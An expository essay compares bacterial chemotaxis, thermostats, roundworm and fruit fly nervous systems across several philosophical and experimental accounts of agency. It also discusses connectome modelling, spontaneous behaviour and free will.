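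In the fast part of the mechanism, several thousand receptor proteins in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which drifts across the cell to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, and within a fraction of a second the cell is tumbling less often.

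If nothing else happened, a cell that reached a rich spot would hardly ever tumble and would swim straight out again. A slower process, methylation, prevents this. One enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors at a roughly steady rate, and each tag makes CheA more active. Another enzyme removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is more active. A simple model is:

dm/dt = r − bA

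Here m is the number of methyl groups on a receptor, A is the activity of CheA, r is the rate at which the cell adds methyl groups, and b sets how strongly CheA's activity speeds up their removal. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when A = r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. With r = 1 and b = 2, the resting activity is 0.5. If a rise in aspartate, an attractant, pushes the activity down to 0.2, the cell adds methyl groups at a rate of 1 and removes them at a rate of 0.4. They build up until the activity returns to 0.5, and the cell then tumbles as often as before.

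The tags take time to build up, so their number reflects the aspartate concentration a few seconds ago, while aspartate binding reflects the current concentration. CheA's activity depends on both. The cell therefore has a short memory, although it stores no record of individual past concentrations.

### The same loop in a thermostat

The simplest thermostat, which turns the heater on below 20°C and off above it, has no memory. Most household thermostats leave a gap between the two temperatures, for example on below 19°C and off above 21°C, so that the heater doesn't keep switching on and off. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last passed, so the position of the switch is one bit of memory.

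More elaborate thermostats use what engineers call proportional-integral-derivative control:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The heater's output u depends on e, the gap between the set temperature and the actual one. The three terms respond to the present gap, the running total of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set how much each term counts.

Methylation in *E. coli* acts as the integral term in a control loop. The number of methyl tags changes at a rate proportional to the gap between CheA's activity and its resting level, so it is a running total of past gaps. A thermostat with an integral term therefore has much the same kind of control loop as the bacterium, including a memory. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) mention such thermostats in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* and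 observe that most people still wouldn't call one a true agent.

Counting parts doesn't explain the difference either. The system that controls the bacterium's swimming uses about five kinds of receptor and six other kinds of protein, and the model above has one changing quantity besides its input, while the chip in a smart thermostat has millions of transistors. The whole cell also contains millions of protein molecules, but the same molecules are still there just after the cell bursts, when it can no longer swim.

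### Self-maintenance

A bacterium, unlike a thermostat, uses what it finds to maintain itself. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, base their account of agency on this difference. They require an agent to be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. It must also be a source of activity, not just something the environment acts on, a condition they call asymmetry. And it must regulate its activity according to norms, so that things can go well or badly for it. They conclude that even minimal proto-cells, which are much simpler than *E. coli*, can be agents, and they do not restrict agency to living things.

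The thermostat falls short on individuality because nothing about the device settles whether it is just the sensor and switch on the wall or also includes the heater in the cellar. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on an outside observer to draw the boundary, because that observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. *E. coli* builds its own boundary out of molecules it takes in. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, describe how cells also keep their membranes at the right fluidity by changing the mix of fats in them. So a cell, unlike a thermostat, regulates itself as well as its surroundings.

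Asymmetry gives a similar result. The bacterium's motors run on a flow of protons across its membrane that its own metabolism maintains, and it keeps running and tumbling even in a uniform, unchanging liquid. A thermostat does nothing while the room stays at the right temperature, and when it does act, the energy comes from the mains. Potter and Mitchell have a similar requirement, that an agent start activity from within.

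A thermostat's norm, such as 20°C, is chosen by somebody else, and the thermostat is no worse off in a freezing room. But a bacterium that keeps failing to find food will eventually be unable to run its motors or repair its membrane. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and mutants that can no longer digest a sugar may still be attracted to it, because the receptors detect particular molecules rather than nourishment. So the norm has to apply to the cell as a whole, which usually benefits from swimming towards these molecules, and not to each movement.

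The philosopher Alvaro Moreno has made the required organisation more specific. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) explains that his minimal agent consists of a network of processes that produces the system and a partly independent subsystem that controls how the system interacts with its environment. In *E. coli*, the network is metabolism and the subsystem controls swimming. A thermostat has a control system but no metabolism. A candle flame helps sustain itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no separate part that regulates this.

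Rosslenbroich and colleagues think this requirement is too strict. They consider metabolism a form of agency, so every living cell is an agent, including the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside aphids. Militello reports that *Buchnera* can't swim but has kept its flagellar genes, and probably uses the resulting proteins to transport other proteins. He argues that living inside a host restricts such bacteria's agency without necessarily removing it. On both views, the cell's agency depends on which processes it has and what they do for it.

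Nobody can calculate whether a system meets these conditions. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* attributes this criticism to McGregor, who called the definition hard to formalise and preferred to interpret systems from the outside, by asking whether it helps to treat them as having beliefs and desires.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned that approach into an experimental test. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

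Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.3, so a mouse that knows its surroundings heads right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and the mouse heads left once it has learned about the change. It would also head left if q kept its original value and p fell to 0.25, because it would then usually slip to the right.

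Kenton and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph, which can be drawn in two rows. The lower row contains the events of a single trial. An arrow runs from the mouse's choice, D, to its position, X, and another from X to U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The upper row contains the mechanisms, which are the rules that govern these events. The mouse's policy is above D, the slipperiness p is above X, and the cheese's location q is above U, each with an arrow down to its event.

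Two arrows along the upper row, from p and q back to the policy, show that the mouse is an agent. They are there because a change in the ice or the cheese changes how the mouse chooses. In a system without agents, changing how one part works usually doesn't change how the other parts work.

Further experiments identify the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting to the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues therefore label D a decision and U the goal it serves.

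A thermostat fails the same test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. Its policy doesn't change, so by this definition it is not an agent. But Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, and that the thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. They treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

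Kenton and colleagues do not discuss bacteria, but suppose that aspartate became poisonous. Methylation would keep adjusting a cell's sensitivity to it but would not make the cell swim away from it. Over many generations, mutants that ignored aspartate would leave more descendants, and the population's policy would change. A single cell is therefore largely like a thermostat, with natural selection in place of a designer. A partial exception is a receptor that responds to the cell's own energy production, which lets the cell move away from a place that no longer supplies energy. Whether this is a change of policy or another input to a fixed policy depends on how one describes the policy.

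MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Kenton's, think adaptation by evolution counts toward agency. Following Dennett, they distinguish systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They list bacteria among agents and treat agency as a matter of degree, with people above fish and fish above thermostats. One of their dimensions of agency is Dennett's degrees of freedom, measured by the number of options a system has. On that dimension *E. coli*, which can run or tumble, scores no higher than a thermostat, which can switch on or off.

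Counting the creation process as part of the system has odd results for artefacts. A hammer would have a different shape if nails were different, so the hammer and its makers together adapt. But the makers were already agents, and the hammer adds nothing to their agency. A reader of the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of an agent as a physical thing and would find it counterintuitive to combine a system with its creation process.

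The bacterium is a harder case because it has no maker to whom we could attribute its agency. Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right about where the bacterium's goals come from. It is less convincing about what is acting when a single cell swims toward higher concentrations of aspartate, because the cell itself does the swimming, even though its lineage is what adapts.

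*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more technical objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent in only one version. They can reply that a change to the mouse's mechanism is one that lasts over many trials, long enough for the mouse to learn, but somebody still has to decide whether the change must last an hour or ten thousand generations for the bacterium.

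### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues look at how a system transforms its input, and propose a condition that any agent must meet but that isn't enough for agency by itself. They divide systems into three classes. In class I, the output R follows the input I directly:

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

The gain α may drift over time but never in response to the input, and ε is random noise. Such a system has no memory, and apart from the noise, one could work out the input from the output. In class II, the system transforms its input in a way that one can't reverse:

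R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

The response may also depend on earlier inputs through an internal state, but the transformation T stays the same. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this may describe some people with blindsight, who respond to objects they aren't conscious of seeing after damage to the visual cortex. In class III, the transformation itself changes with the system's history:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

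T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

After each response, the rule G produces a new transformation, so the same input may have a different effect later. Kagan and colleagues hold that genuine agency arises only in systems that change in this way.

Three simulated devices illustrate the classes: a thermostatic switch; a memristor, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before; and a memristor with slow adjustments modelled on those of biological receptors. Plotted against a regularly repeating input, the switch's output forms two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor's output traces the same loop each time, which indicates memory, while the adjustable memristor's loop gradually shifts.

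Kagan and colleagues don't classify any bacterium, but *E. coli* seems to belong in class III. CheA's activity at one moment affects the number of methyl groups on the receptors, which affects how the receptors respond the next moment, so the methylation equation serves as G.

Their treatment of thermostats is less clear. They put classical on/off thermostats in class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, their example of feedback control, in class II. Engineers commonly use the two names for the same kind of control. The classification would make sense if a bang-bang thermostat had separate temperatures for switching on and off, because its switch would then have a memory, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the simplest thermostat fits class I badly, because you can't recover its input from its output. If the heater is on, you know that the room is below 20°C, but not whether it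 is 19°C or 5°C. Kagan and colleagues also include applying a threshold among the things that T can do. In their simulation, a fixed rhythm switches the thermostat's gain regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to the temperature.

The border between classes II and III also depends on how one describes a system. The ordinary memristor has an internal state that changes with its input, and Kagan and colleagues treat this change as part of a fixed T. The adjustable memristor also has a gain and a bias that change. The equations for these are just as fixed, but Kagan and colleagues say that T is changing. One could instead treat the number of methyl groups in *E. coli* as an internal state, write one fixed rule for the whole process, and put the bacterium in class II. Similarly, the strength of a synapse is a parameter in one model and a degree of freedom in another.

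Kagan and colleagues could reply that class III adjustments are much slower than ordinary responses. That is true of methylation, but it makes the distinction one of degree. A smart thermostat that learns how quickly a house warms up and changes its timing accordingly also qualifies, because it satisfies the class III equations. The condition is only supposed to be necessary, so this doesn't refute it, but something else would have to separate that thermostat from the bacterium.

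### Borders and causes inside simulated agents

Larissa Albantakis and co-authors use integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another, to look for agents inside larger networks. Following this work, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, define an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions whose causes originate within it. The borders are those of a complex in integrated information theory.

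*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) examines what the borders add, using simulated creatures that evolved to play a simple game. Blocks fall from the top of a small grid, and the creature moves left or right to catch those one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. Its brain has at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. Of 50 populations that evolved for 60,000 generations, 13 produced perfect players, and six of those had recurrent connections.

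Albantakis compares two of the perfect players. One has a purely feed-forward brain with no integrated information, so any border around it would be arbitrary. In the other, two hidden elements affect each other and form a tiny whole with a causal border that leaves out the sensors and motors. Both players always catch the small blocks and look as if they are trying to. If a causal border is the criterion, success at a task can't show that a system has goals of its own.

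Integration did seem to help in a harder game that required more memory, where evolution produced more integrated brains. An integrated network can also do the same job with fewer parts than a feed-forward one, so a limit on the number of parts favours the kind of structure that Albantakis thinks agents need.

Juel and colleagues measured how much of such creatures' behavior was caused from within. They worked out which sensors and hidden elements had caused each movement and how strongly, then traced the causes of those causes back through up to 15 time steps. They compared creatures that had evolved with two sensors, with only one, or with two sensors and a harder task. Fewer populations learned to play well with one sensor (11 out of 50 reached a score of 80%), but in those that did, the hidden elements accounted for a larger share of the causes. The harder task also led to longer causal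 chains, but the hidden elements' share was no larger. Internal causation therefore depends on what the creature has to remember and what it can sense, and a harder task doesn't always raise every measure of it.

These experiments bear mainly on the second half of the definition. A simulated brain doesn't maintain itself, because the computer keeps it in place whatever it does. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that they called the creatures agents from the start, and that a stricter approach would require identifying which elements make up the agent.

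The simplest thermostat has no causal border, because signals inside it pass only from sensor to switch, and the switch affects the sensor only by changing the temperature of the room. In *E. coli*, CheA influences the enzyme that removes methyl groups, and the methyl groups influence CheA. The cell also maintains a physical border. It probably meets both halves of the definition, but this is inferred from how its parts are connected, because calculating the integrated information of a whole cell isn't feasible.

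Finding a bacterium's causal border might not require analysing it molecule by molecule. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) built a simulated player out of 72 logic gates and found more integrated information when they treated groups of gates as single elements than when they analysed each gate separately. A bacterium's border might similarly appear at the level of whole pathways.

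Having a border isn't the same as having goals. Albantakis thinks that goals a system has for itself, rather than ones an observer attributes to it, "certainly require an enormous amount of mechanisms", though *A Tale of Two Animats* doesn't say how many. If this is right, size matters again as a minimum, and a bacterium could be an individual with causal borders but have too few mechanisms for goals of its own.

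### Does agency depend on the choice of frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can determine whether something is an agent only after making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, split the condition about norms into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to it, and argue that each condition depends on the frame.

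An observer has to choose where to draw a system's boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could be counted as part of the person or not. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. If the model leaves out a goal, the method can label one of the goal's causes as the goal instead.

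Goals are even easier to assign. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Observing behaviour can't identify a unique goal, because any behaviour maximises a reward function that gives every outcome a value of zero. Adaptation also depends on the frame. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find a similar difficulty in attempts to detect goals in AI systems. Behavioural tests depend on how the researcher formalises goals and agents, and looking inside the system depends on how the researcher interprets its internal states.

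Kagan and colleagues reply in a footnote that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. The argument also applies to their own hierarchy, because the bacterium's class depends on whether one calls methylation a state or a change in the transformation.

A better reply is that something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the track or to another train, but there is a right answer in each case, and physicists can convert one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rules for converting between frames, and they leave a precise definition of frames to later work. They do mention that one could choose the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does.

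That rule would treat the thermostat and the bacterium differently. A boundary through the middle of an *E. coli* cell would explain very little, and neither half would keep itself going. The whole cell inside its membrane does. There is no similar basis for deciding whether the thermostat includes the heater. Abel and colleagues could answer that paying attention to self-maintenance is itself a choice. It is, but the bacterium maintains itself and the thermostat doesn't, whatever anyone prefers.

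Some of the verdicts below come directly from the sources. Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat, as do Kagan and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues rank it below a fish and count bacteria as agents. The remaining verdicts come from applying each criterion to the mechanisms described above.

| Criterion | Simple on/off thermostat | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues: individuality, asymmetry and norms | Not an agent: others set its boundary and its norm | Agent: it maintains itself and can fail to |
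| Kenton and colleagues: policy would adapt if actions had different effects | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its creation process | Largely not an agent as a single cell, but an agent together with its evolution |
| MacDermott and colleagues: several dimensions, each a matter of degree | Low on the scale | Agent, with evolution as a slow form of adaptation |
| Kagan and colleagues: class III processing, necessary but not sufficient | Class I, so not an agent | Probably class III, so it may be an agent |
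| Juel and colleagues: self-maintained causal borders and actions caused from within | Not an agent: signals inside it pass one way | Probably an agent, though the calculation is infeasible |
| Abel and colleagues: no verdict without a reference frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

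## The roundworm and the fruit fly: choice in small nervous systems

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, searches for food in much the same way as *E. coli*, changing direction less often when an attractive smell is getting stronger. Unlike the bacterium, it does this with a nervous system of 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists have had a map of those connections, called a connectome, since 1986, so if a wiring diagram were enough to predict what an animal will do, we would expect to have found that out in this worm first.

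### One smell, different responses

The worm begins a change of direction by backing up, a movement called a reversal. *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit* (Gordus, Pokala and colleagues, 2015) traced the signal from the worm's nose to this movement. A pair of neurons called AWC detects isoamyl alcohol, a smell that attracts worms. AWC reliably goes quiet when the smell arrives, which makes reversals less likely. But the worm's behaviour varies, even when the smell is a thousand times stronger than the faintest it can detect. The variation must therefore enter somewhere between AWC and AVA, the pair of command neurons behind most reversals.

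Two other pairs of neurons, AIB and RIM, connect them. Gordus and colleagues engineered worms in which active neurons glow, and found that AIB, RIM and AVA each switch between high and low activity and spend little time in between. Of the eight possible combinations, only three lasted longer than ten seconds: all on, all off, and AIB alone on. If the smell arrived when only AIB was on, AIB always switched off quickly. If all three were on, they switched off after an unpredictable delay or not at all.

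To test whether RIM was interfering, the researchers gave it a fruit fly protein that silences a neuron when histamine is present, which worms don't use as a signal. With RIM silent, AIB and AVA responded to the smell faster and more reliably. In another strain, tetanus toxin stopped RIM from releasing chemicals at its synapses but left its direct electrical connections intact. More than 80% of the neurons then switched off promptly when the smell arrived. Freely moving worms with the toxin also responded more consistently.

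The toxin experiment leaves the worm with all 302 neurons and only stops RIM from acting on its neighbours through chemical synapses. The worm then comes closer to giving one fixed response to each stimulus, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference.

Counting connections by type would also have been misleading. Most of the worm's connections run forward, from sensory neurons towards muscles, but Brembs (2015) points out in *watching a paradigm shift in neuroscience* that the variability comes from the feedback connections. A small share of the connections can therefore make a large difference. Most of the recordings came from worms that were held still and treated with a drug that may alter neural activity, and the on states were shorter in worms that could move. Other neurons almost certainly take part too.

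### What the wiring diagram leaves out

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the worm's wiring diagram with how its neurons affect one another. They stimulated neurons in the head one at a time with light, for up to half a second, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, the unstimulated neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

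They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But on the measure they used, the simulation's predictions were worse overall than guessing the average response every time. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, while some with no strong path between them did.

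One reason is that a wiring diagram shows where a synapse is but often not how strong it is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Some connections may even switch between the two. *Decoding the intensity of sensory input by two glutamate receptors* reports that AIB excites RIM when the worm meets a high concentration of quinine, a bitter substance, and suggests that the same connection inhibits RIM when the stimulus is weak. Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

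Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and can affect any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only without synapses. They suggest that this signalling may suit the worm because it is so small, and that it might be slower or weaker across a mammal's brain.

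The engineered worms moved at less than a fifth of the normal speed, and the simulation relied on assumptions that may be wrong. But neither the responses to RID nor the lack of response between many connected neurons depends on the simulation.

So anyone who thinks agency depends on structure must mean more than the wiring diagram. Causal structure, which is close to what Randi and colleagues measured, includes the strength and sign of each connection, as well as signals that travel between neurons without a wired connection. It also changes over time. The results from RIM show that it depends on what the neurons are already doing, and *NMDAR-mediated modulation of gap junction circuit regulates olfactory learning in C. elegans* reports that learning alters how AIB, AVA and RIM respond to smells.

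*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the roundworm neurons that control forward and backward movement, but it still uses stimulation experiments to check which connections excite and which inhibit. A map of connections might also miss chemical changes as an animal matures. *Behavioral ontogeny in a pelagic tunicate reveals developmental maturation and context-dependent modulation* (Tolstenkov, da Silva Mazzarini Baldinotti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change in *Oikopleura*, a tiny sea animal with only 60 to 78 neurons in its brain. Adults swim about eight times as fast as juveniles and explore much more. The number of neurons changes little between these stages, so it explains very little of the difference, but more of the neurons come to make the signalling chemical acetylcholine. This chemical change may be only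 part of the explanation, because the muscles and their nerve supply also mature.

### From a fly's connectome to its neurons' activity

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, reconstructed from electron microscope images of one female. The connectome contains 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has, and 54.5 million synapses.

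Another fly's brain would not match this one exactly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares it with a partial map of a second fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both, but their strengths varied a surprising amount. One fly also had almost twice as many cells of the most common type in the mushroom body, a region flies need for learning and memory.

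In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the wiring alone that six types of visual neuron detect the orientation of edges and contribute to seeing shapes. Experiments can now test these predictions.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, could check their predictions immediately because biologists have spent decades studying how flies see motion. Their model of part of the visual system had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the connectome, and used data on gene activity to infer which connections excite and which inhibit. That left 734 unknown parameters: two for each type of neuron, describing its resting voltage and how fast it responds, and one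 for the strength of a single synapse between each connected pair of types.

Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, rather than by fitting them to recordings of neurons. They compared its simulated neurons with results from 26 earlier studies only after training. They trained 50 versions and kept the ten best. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across the ten models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons known to respond to movement in particular directions.

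When the researchers kept the wiring but set the parameters at random, the models still predicted most of the neurons' preferences for light or dark, but predicted their preferences for direction poorly. So the wiring alone determines some of what these neurons do, but not all of it. The wiring and the task together don't determine the parameters either, because the trained versions reached similar performance with different values.

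The figure of 734 illustrates why a parameter count alone is not very informative. Without the connectome, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million values. The fly's visual system is the same in either case, but the count fell because they knew more about how its parts are arranged.

The fly model probably did better than the worm simulation in part because its test was easier. Predicting whether a type of neuron prefers light or dark is less demanding than predicting the size of the response in every pair. The fly's visual system is also unusually regular, with the same small circuit repeated hundreds of times. The researchers had a good idea of what that system is for, whereas nobody could specify a single task for a whole brain.

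### A fly in a white drum

The visual model responds to whatever video it is shown, but a living fly also acts when nothing around it changes. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued fruit flies to small hooks and suspended them inside a plain white cylinder, lit evenly from behind. Each fly beat its wings in place while a meter recorded the twisting force of its attempts to turn. In the main group of 13 flies, nothing a fly did changed what it saw. Flies in two other groups of 13 could change their view, because their attempts to turn rotated a drum marked with either a single stripe or a regular pattern.

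The flies in the white drum kept making sharp turns for the full 30 minutes. Maye and colleagues tested a series of increasingly complicated random processes to find out whether the timing of these turns was just noise.

In the simplest random model, a turn is equally likely at every moment, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. This model failed because the flies had too many long gaps between turns. A random process whose average rate also drifts at random can produce long gaps, so the researchers next looked at the order of the gaps. Suppose a fly's gaps last 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6 seconds. Shuffling them might give 1, 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, which breaks the pattern of short gaps following short ones. If the process has no memory, shuffling makes no important difference. It did make a difference for the flies, which suggests that the timing of earlier turns affects later ones.

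Maye and colleagues then used part of each recording to forecast the rest. They gave more and more weight to past moments that resembled the present one. This weighting improves forecasts if the behaviour comes from a nonlinear system, where effects aren't proportional to their causes, but not if the behaviour is essentially noise. It improved forecasts of the gaps slightly and of the raw turning force more clearly. Forecasts of a simulated fly improved in the same way only when its settings made it unstable, so that tiny differences grew. With those settings, its turning no longer looked much like a real fly's. The researchers concluded that the fly's brain has its own process for starting turns, which is largely deterministic but still unpredictable. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* re-analysed the data with different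 measures and also found little randomness.

I would put more confidence in some parts of this than others.

The evidence that the turns were not responses to outside events is strong, because the surroundings were so constant. The claim about instability is weaker, because it depends on comparison with one simulation and the tests rule out only some kinds of random process.

### Variability and control

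Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly experiment, thinks this kind of spontaneity is the biological basis of free will. His paper *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs 2010) starts with the dangers of being predictable. Many fish escape by bending sharply away from a disturbance in the water. The tentacled snake exploits this by keeping its head on one side of the fish and disturbing the water on the other side with its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Animals that vary their behaviour are harder to exploit, and they can discover solutions that a fixed response would never reach.

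Brembs describes free will as having two stages. The brain first generates options in a partly unpredictable way, then selects among them according to the animal's needs, desires and character. Free will is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful question is how much of it a given animal has. Brembs also thinks free will doesn't require consciousness, so the argument doesn't depend on whether insects have experiences.

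One objection is that behaviour can vary without being controlled, as when a roulette wheel lands unpredictably without choosing a number. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that follow deterministic rules, yet vary their behaviour in ways an observer can't trace to a source. The paper suggests that this could shed light on free will, but one could just as well conclude that spontaneous variety is easy to produce and is weak evidence of free will.

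Brembs agrees that randomness is not enough, and notes that nobody would blame a person for harm done during an epileptic seizure. A different experiment with tethered flies gives better evidence of control. At first a fly turns left and right equally often. If an infrared beam heats the fly whenever it starts to turn left, it learns to stop turning left. The fly has no advance cue that turning matters, so it has to try different movements and register what follows. This is much closer to the second stage than anything in the white drum, because the consequences of the fly's actions change how it acts later.

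The heated fly also does better than the bacterium on the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, because it changes its policy within one experiment rather than over many generations.

Another experiment that Brembs describes shows how an insect distinguishes its own movements from changes in the world. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt put hoverflies inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder turned, the flies turned with it. When a fly turned by itself, its eyes received much the same moving image, but it didn't try to correct for it. The researchers then rotated the flies' heads by 180 degrees and glued them in place, which swapped the positions of the left and right eyes. As soon as the flies began to walk, they ran in uncontrollable circles, evidently because the image moved in the opposite direction from the one they expected. The operation changed only how the flies' eyes related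 to their bodies, not how many neurons they had.

It is harder to tell whether any of these animals could have done otherwise. Brembs cites an old observation by the geneticist Seymour Benzer that if some flies run towards a light and others don't, each group splits in the same proportions when tested again. You'd expect this if every fly decided afresh each time, whereas flies with fixed preferences would repeat their first choice. *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021), which Brembs co-wrote, repeated this kind of test in a maze where about 70% of flies chose the bright arm and 30% the dark one. It found that both spontaneity and lasting individual differences play a part.

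None of this shows that an animal in exactly the same condition could act differently. The experimenters kept the surroundings the same, but the animal's brain was not in the same state each time, and in the worm that state accounts for much of the variation. To show that animals aren't simple stimulus-response machines, Brembs needs only the claim that the environment doesn't determine what they do. People who think free will requires more than one possible future, given everything about the present, will want evidence that the animal could have acted differently in the same condition.

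### When the animal itself is the cause

If the state of RIM helps explain why a worm ignored a smell, RIM may seem to have caused the behaviour instead of the worm. Potter and Mitchell distinguish three things that could determine an animal's behaviour and leave the animal itself with no causal role: its environment, one of its parts, and the physics of its smallest components. They propose eight conditions that together would let the whole organism count as a cause.

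| Condition | What it requires | Which threat it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay out of balance with the surroundings | The environment |
| Persistence | Keeping the same organisation going over time | The environment |
| Endogenous activity | Starting activity from within | The environment |
| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on one another too closely to treat separately | A single part |
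| Low-level indeterminacy | Physical details that don't fully fix what happens next | The smallest components |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a pattern, not on its exact details | The smallest components |
| Historicity | An organisation shaped by evolution and learning | The smallest components |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole organism | A single part, such as one belief or desire |

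The argument relies heavily on multiple realisability. A state is multiply realisable if several different arrangements of the parts would each amount to it. Philosophers often use the term for the idea that the same mental state could occur in brains made of different materials, but Potter and Mitchell apply it within a single nervous system.

Take a neuron with five inputs that fires if at least three of them are active. The inputs can form 32 patterns, and 16 of them make the neuron fire. Suppose it fires when only inputs 1, 2 and 3 are active. If input 4 had been active instead of input 3, the neuron would still have fired. If only inputs 1 and 2 had been active, it would not have. So the neuron fired because at least three inputs were active, and it didn't matter which ones.

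Potter and Mitchell add the common assumption that if A caused X, then X would not have happened without A. By this test, the exact pattern, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 active and the others inactive, was not the cause, because 15 other patterns would have had the same result. They conclude that the cause was the higher-level pattern, that at least three inputs were active, since the result would not have happened without it. The same reasoning applies to groups of neurons, where a receiving group may respond to the overall pattern of activity rather than its details. This depends on structure, because without the threshold a small change in the inputs would usually change the output too.

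A critic can reply that the exact pattern was still sufficient for the neuron to fire, and that "at least three inputs" only abbreviates a list of 16 physical possibilities. The argument gives a good reason to describe the cause at the higher level, but it less clearly shows that anything beyond the parts is at work. The argument also applies to a thermostat, which responds to the average motion of the air molecules, not each one's path. Potter and Mitchell can accept this, because multiple realisability is only one of their eight conditions and a thermostat fails several others.

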